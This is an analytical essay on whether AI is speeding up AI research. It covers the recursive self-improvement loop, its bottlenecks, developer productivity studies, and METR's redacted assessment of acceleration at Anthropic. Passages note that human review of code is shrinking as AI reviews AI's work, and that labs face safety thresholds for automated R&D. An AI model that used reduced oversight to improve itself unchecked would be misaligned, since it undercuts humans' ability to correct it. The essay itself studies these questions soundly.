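That correction matters if $r$ is close to 1. Lowering efficiency growth from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold reduces $r$ by about a quarter, which would take an estimate of 1.2 below the threshold of 1. Labs could measure the real correction, and Davidson urges them to publish the data.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and separated capability gains due to more compute from those due to better methods. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If staff and experiment compute each triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a sixfold gain gives an $r$ of 1.6 instead of 1, before any correction for scale.

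In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders had generally overestimated these figures. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

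These statements are consistent if labs need chips mostly to find better methods, not to train the final model. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its products and the rest for other training, much of it experimental. A cheap final run therefore doesn't show that a lab could make the same progress with a fraction of the chips.

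The disclosure also covers only "most" Claude models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and guesses that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one. If so, the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

Some recent gains came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored only 137. A lab can therefore make large gains without a bigger pretraining run, at least where it can score the model's answers.

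Data may account for some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the argument that most algorithmic progress consists of better text filtering and better post-training material. They expect filtering to give only a one-time boost. Models could keep producing new post-training material, but it would help most in fields where it can be checked. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. It warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

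### Research taste and human review

Poor research taste makes the shortage of compute worse. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and 10% of its researchers' ideas work but only 5% of an AI's do. If the lab replaces the researchers with the AI, it needs twice as many chips to find the same number of improvements. Extra AI researchers don't help, because the lab already has more ideas than it can test.

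By the same arithmetic, an AI with *better* taste than people would have an advantage. If 20% of its ideas worked, the lab would find twice as many improvements with the same chips. So the quality of AI researchers may matter more than their number once experiments are the scarce input.

The evidence on AI's taste is mixed. Mythos Preview had a 64% success rate against Anthropic's researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the best evidence for an acceleration, but that rate comes only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In METR's view, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised it in a November 2026 post, AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

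Agents may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compared the cost of improvements by agents and people in the NanoGPT speedrun. Based on interviews with contributors, it estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that an agent found its first improvements for less, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. In their account, agents quickly find the easy improvements.

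But the agent's curve came from a single run, and Claude Fable 5 kept improving for days in Prime Intellect's version of the contest, so it's too early to treat the plateau as a permanent feature of AI research.

Human review could become the slowest step even if AI's ideas and code are good. Say a change to a lab's code takes people eight hours to write and one hour to review. If AI writes it instantly, people spend one hour per change instead of nine, so they can get through at most nine times as many changes, however many AI agents are writing code. If the AI's code is harder to follow and takes two hours to review, the limit falls to 4.5 times as many.

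A lab can lift this limit by letting AI review AI's work, and Anthropic's prospectus says that Claude already reviews code. But an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that the AI author makes, as models do when they grade their own answers. A bad change to training code can damage the next model, so careless review could also slow progress. Safety is another reason to keep people involved, and Kaplan writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The time people spend on review is therefore partly a policy choice, and competition will pressure labs to reduce it.

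### Long training runs, chips and power

A long training run delays the next round of improvement and takes chips away from experiments. In 2025 Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips and that a training run of $10^{27}$ operations would need at least 200,000 of them. The run would use about half of the company's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" in the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

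Most 2026 Claude models needed less than a tenth as many operations. On the same 200,000 chips, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about nine days if the work divided evenly. Long runs therefore look like a weaker limit than they did in 2025, though a lab that wants the best model may prefer to use any savings to train a bigger one. Testing the finished model also takes time.

The supply of chips will probably slow the loop too. AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Part of that growth was easy because factories already made huge numbers of graphics chips and could quickly switch to AI chips, a switch the industry can't repeat.

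Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent growth rate for compute of about 3.3-fold a year and raise the possibility that AI could "run out of GDP". If compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, buying 3.3 times as much compute every year means spending 2.2 times as much money. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year to September 2027. If its spending grew from that level at 2.2-fold a year, after five years it would be spending about $3.6 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the current output of the US economy. Nobody would finance that unless AI had already transformed the economy.

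Data centres also need electricity and local consent. Opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth over three years. That sum is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed to purchases and leases, so local opposition has been a minor obstacle so far. It could grow if electricity prices rise or people come to fear AI more.

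### Which bottleneck could stop the acceleration?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, models the loop as a chain. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. The model then adds the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones ($\beta$ in the growth equation).

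In this model, a bottleneck weakens the link between labour and research effort as labour grows. With equal weights, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research effort. After labour has risen tenfold, another 1% still adds 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas, but only 0.09% if $\sigma$ is 0.5. In the second case, the loop has lost more than four fifths of its strength. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, with no change in how clever the AI is.

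A temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", could also happen if AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose two necessary stages of training each use half the compute. If AI improves one stage until it needs almost no compute, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Similarly, if a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, further optimization can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts that are easy to test, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new networks.

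They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. A loop that improved only the narrow abilities could still accelerate, bringing rapid progress in mathematics and programming while messier work changed slowly. AI research would speed up, but shareholders would gain much less than they might expect.

They concluded in September 2026 that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration but seemed to be strengthening. Two months later METR reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that assessment.

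Human review, long training runs and chip shortages mainly slow the loop, by making each round take longer or limiting how many experiments a lab can run. Labs can ease all three constraints with enough money or a change of policy. Tasks that AI never learns to do could stop the acceleration, but the share of work that AI leads at Anthropic rose so fast in 2026 that it would be risky to assume such tasks will remain.

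A need for frontier-scale experiments is more likely to stall the loop. If compute is fixed, $\sigma$ is 1 and labour and compute have equal weights, doubling software efficiency doubles AI labour but raises research effort only 1.41-fold. Progress then accelerates only if $r$ exceeds 2, and few estimates are that high. If $\sigma$ is well below 1, no realistic $r$ would sustain acceleration for long.

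But better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If useful experiments can stay small, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles, and the threshold for $r$ returns to 1, whatever the value of $\sigma$. If every important idea needs a full-scale test, a lab with a fixed number of chips can't run more tests, and the software loop eventually stops accelerating. Research effort could still grow as fast as the lab added chips.

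## How much faster do developers work with AI?

As long as people do much of a lab's work, the strength of the self-improvement loop depends on their uplift, or how many times as much they get done with AI. Estimates for programmers range from slightly below 1, meaning AI slowed them down, to about 4. Estimates tend to be higher when researchers ask programmers how much AI helps than when they time them.

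### Timing developers with and without AI

The most reliable way to measure the effect is to decide at random whether a developer may use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, producing more code with AI would not by itself count as working faster.

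The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left AI little to add. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, a lot for the models of the time. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might have saved plenty of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

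Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters because many later figures depend on similar judgements.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

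METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect.

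An outside analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this explanation. It found a 6% speedup across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers presumably expected AI to shorten the missing tasks even more. METR also had trouble timing tasks, because people who run several agents at once can't easily say how long any one task took. The best method for measuring uplift therefore no longer worked well for the people who used AI most.

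### Counting what developers produce

Without randomly assigning who uses AI, researchers can compare developers' output before and after they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to that code.

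The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output, and with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate of that effect is 1.46 times as many pull requests. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then kept growing with use.

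The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The effect of AI was larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%), which may partly explain why METR's first trial, on projects that averaged ten years old, found no gain.

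The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use. But they regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code.

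Human review became a bottleneck here, as it could at a lab. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before, and the company coped mostly by having AI review them. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure doesn't capture slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

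*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further towards a finished product. It used data on more than 100,000 people from GitHub, a site where developers share and store code, and compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

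| Measure | Output with AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but developers released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements.

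Much of the extra code may also be worth little. The researchers looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may not have discovered them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, which includes most of the code at an AI lab.

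### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The best-known figures from inside a lab are simple counts. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much faster developers work, because Claude could have reached 80% by replacing people's typing line for line, without anyone getting more done.

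According to Anthropic, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but not necessarily equivalent to four years of Anthropic's most important work. Many staff also thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and had only recently become as good.

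Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought the code figures showed that AI is helpful, but not that it is "a great leap". It also quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Giansiracusa's objection is more useful because it raises the question of how much more research eight times as much code produces.

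### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to answer that question in July 2026. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. If they now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of

$$8^{0.5}\times 1^{0.5}\approx 2.83$$

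The result depends a lot on the share of time spent on code. At 30% the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the shares people said were reasonable.

Kwa's estimate of how much faster developers work with AI depends surprisingly little on how easily code can substitute for other work (the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$), even though how easily compute can substitute for labour could decide whether recursive self-improvement stalls. Kwa starts from the amount of code people wrote, not from how fast they wrote it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time to other work, so they can only have written eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so a smaller coding speedup is enough to explain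 the increase.

| $\sigma$ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to 2.1.
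- AI may help most with code that matters least. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift came out between 2.33 and 2.66, before any correction for wordiness.
- People write things that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project.
- Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than is good for their research.

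If Claude's code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of the remaining increase has almost no value, useful code has grown only 2.2-fold, and the uplift is about 1.5. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

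Kwa's calculation could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, which some colleagues at METR dispute.

The GitHub study suggests a much lower number. In that study, 17.3 times as many lines of code corresponded to 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times the code would mean only about 1.2 times as many finished products. But a researcher's script can be valuable without becoming a product, and many GitHub projects are hobbies, so 1.2 is probably too low for a lab. An uplift of around 2 in spring 2026 seems easier to defend than 1.2 or 4.

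### Asking the staff

The figure of 4 comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude extra work such as diagrams and tidying up. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

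Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading of the 4x figure, which is that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours of work into each hour. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made an error of the same size, their real uplift was about 2.7x, but nobody knows whether such errors have grown or shrunk as the tools improved.

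A survey from outside the labs got lower estimates when it asked about the value of work done with AI instead of its speed. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, about their work between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work was with AI, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart ten times as fast with AI, but the chart may add little to the project.

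Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of their work in only two cases, and in both it was confident that the person had exaggerated. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied.

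Surveys can also err low when a high answer would be inconvenient. Before the poll of 130 people, Anthropic had asked 16 employees about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as part of its case that the model posed little risk. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The lowest possible answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told staff on the form that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of ability in or out, and METR thought it plausible that this nudged them somewhat towards ruling it out.

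Five of the 16 employees nevertheless gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also noted that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone, a possibility the survey hardly addressed.

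### What faster developers mean for the pace of progress

If a lab's researchers get twice as much done but its stock of chips stays the same, the lab doesn't progress twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, and Kwa uses the same weights. On that basis, research speeds up by a factor equal to the uplift in researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55.

| Estimate | Uplift | Pace of research |
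|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, pull requests at one company | 1.46 | 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 | 1.5 times |
| Kwa's central guess for Anthropic | 2.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's poll, median | 4 | 2.1 times |

The weights are little more than an informed guess, and the first two rows aren't about labs. But the table helps explain an apparent contradiction at Anthropic, which stated in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, while its staff were reporting an uplift of 4. By Greenblatt's weights, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5, so Anthropic's statement is hard to reconcile with a true uplift of 4 but fits Kwa's 2.5 fairly well.

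Faster progress at a lab isn't necessarily due to AI. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which under the same weights would alone raise research effort about 1.6-fold annually. An uplift of 2.5 adds roughly that much in total.

Spending on AI is an even weaker guide to its effect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to research. It probably has, but the 100-fold growth doesn't show by how much.

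Progress would keep accelerating only if uplift kept rising as models improve, because an uplift that stayed at 2.5 would raise the pace of research just once. Respondents to METR's survey put the value of AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. By Greenblatt's weights, the rise from 1.3 to 2 would speed up research by about 27%, and the rise from 2 to 2.5 by 13%. Those gains are modest, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could cancel them out.

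## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Faster researchers matter to the self-improvement loop only if they produce better models sooner. That seems to be happening at Anthropic, whose models have, by one measure, improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. It is harder to say how much of the speedup is due to AI, because Anthropic won't publish the best evidence.

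### Capability in hours

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with Rein, who co-wrote the paper. This means Opus 4.5 succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. It may finish them in minutes, and the figure doesn't mean it can work unattended for five hours.

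METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and got a much steeper trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the labs' compute. This is presumably because labs could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used little compute.

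The test has since become too easy for the best models. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, but that METR cautions that measurements at that level are noisy. Estimates for newer models are extrapolations. The writer Benjamin Todd, for example, estimated that the most powerful ones could handle tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, based on a conversion from another index.

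The 50% standard is also lenient. A model that succeeds half the time at each of four steps gets through all four only about 6% of the time. Gary Marcus makes this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and adds that the tasks cover only software development. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Mythos Preview's horizon drops to 4 hours if METR requires 80% success instead. The human times are also generous, because they come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Even so, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

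### Capability in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks, isn't a plain average, because different models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. For a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI, Epoch AI gives this formula:

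$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

- $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the question.
- $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. With $a=1$, the chance rises to 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and 88% if it does by two. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

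Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. Progress therefore more than doubled in speed before AI was doing much AI research. The likely causes were reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so a speedup alone doesn't prove recursive self-improvement.

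In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate because several steadily steepening curves also fit individual measures well. Only WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because labs haven't trained much for that kind of test.

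It is also unclear how much capability a point represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does, so a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Naam reports a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, at 80% success. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year would make that length grow sevenfold each year. The same progress is linear in points and exponential in hours, so "twice as fast" means little more than twice as many points a year.

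### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published their assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, forecasts for a future model, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to an Associated Press story on NewsBreak.

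The main public finding uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks almost twice as fast as before.

The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of only 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was higher because it added newer, unreleased models.

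METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about whether they measure the right thing.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the October 2026 speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. People were mostly using AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions hadn't caused much of the speed-up, but METR saw signs that they would soon play a larger role.

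METR saw no sign that compute, data or new algorithms would become a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as more information arrived.

Before the assessment, METR would have found a large acceleration surprising. Ideas get harder to find, and progress depends partly on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the internal data, most of the staff on the project thought the pace of progress had probably doubled, though METR says they still disagreed. I count it in METR's favour that its staff reached a conclusion they hadn't expected, but outsiders can't check how they reached it.

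### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing evidence, but it concedes that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That argument is reasonable if the missing pages describe training methods, but weaker for something like a growth rate. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

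Even full publication might not settle the matter. According to METR, much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed as a whole.

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2, the point at which the company's safety policy requires stronger precautions.

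### A new trend, or one big jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports that Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for this gain.

As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19 in one year. If 5 of the 19 came from a single large training run, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. The models would gain 14 points again the next year, unless Anthropic did another such run.

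Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Some public evidence also counts against a one-time jump with no lasting change in pace. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, newer models should have pulled the estimate down, yet adding them raised it from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz similarly says that one could argue for a single step at Mythos from the public models alone, but not once the internal models are included. The internal models might have come from larger training runs too, which outsiders can't check.

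METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version showed a speed-up by a factor of around two. This makes a statistical fluke less likely, but it doesn't address Ord's objection, which is about why the scores rose.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against their models instead of its own earlier ones, and Naam thinks much of it came from closing the gap to the leaders. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the invented example, if a normal pace had been 12 points a year instead of 10, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 to 1.6. Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far above the trend on the broader ECI, which fits this explanation because a model can be a big step for its developer without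 being one for the industry.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tested it against public data, but the test convinced him. So the speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, though it may be closer to 1.4 than to 2.

All of this evidence comes from tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The index can also understate progress. According to METR, AI's mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve some of the most famous open problems in the field.

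### How much of it is due to AI?

METR has published only limited evidence for crediting AI with the speed-up. Researchers said in interviews that AI had sped up their work a lot. One, whom Rodriguez quotes, described promising directions that Anthropic found only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing also fits, since the speed-up began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

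But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. By Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026. AI could still have helped as an assistant before then, and it probably accounted for a growing share of the acceleration during the year. A hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts any of them would have sustained it for a year.

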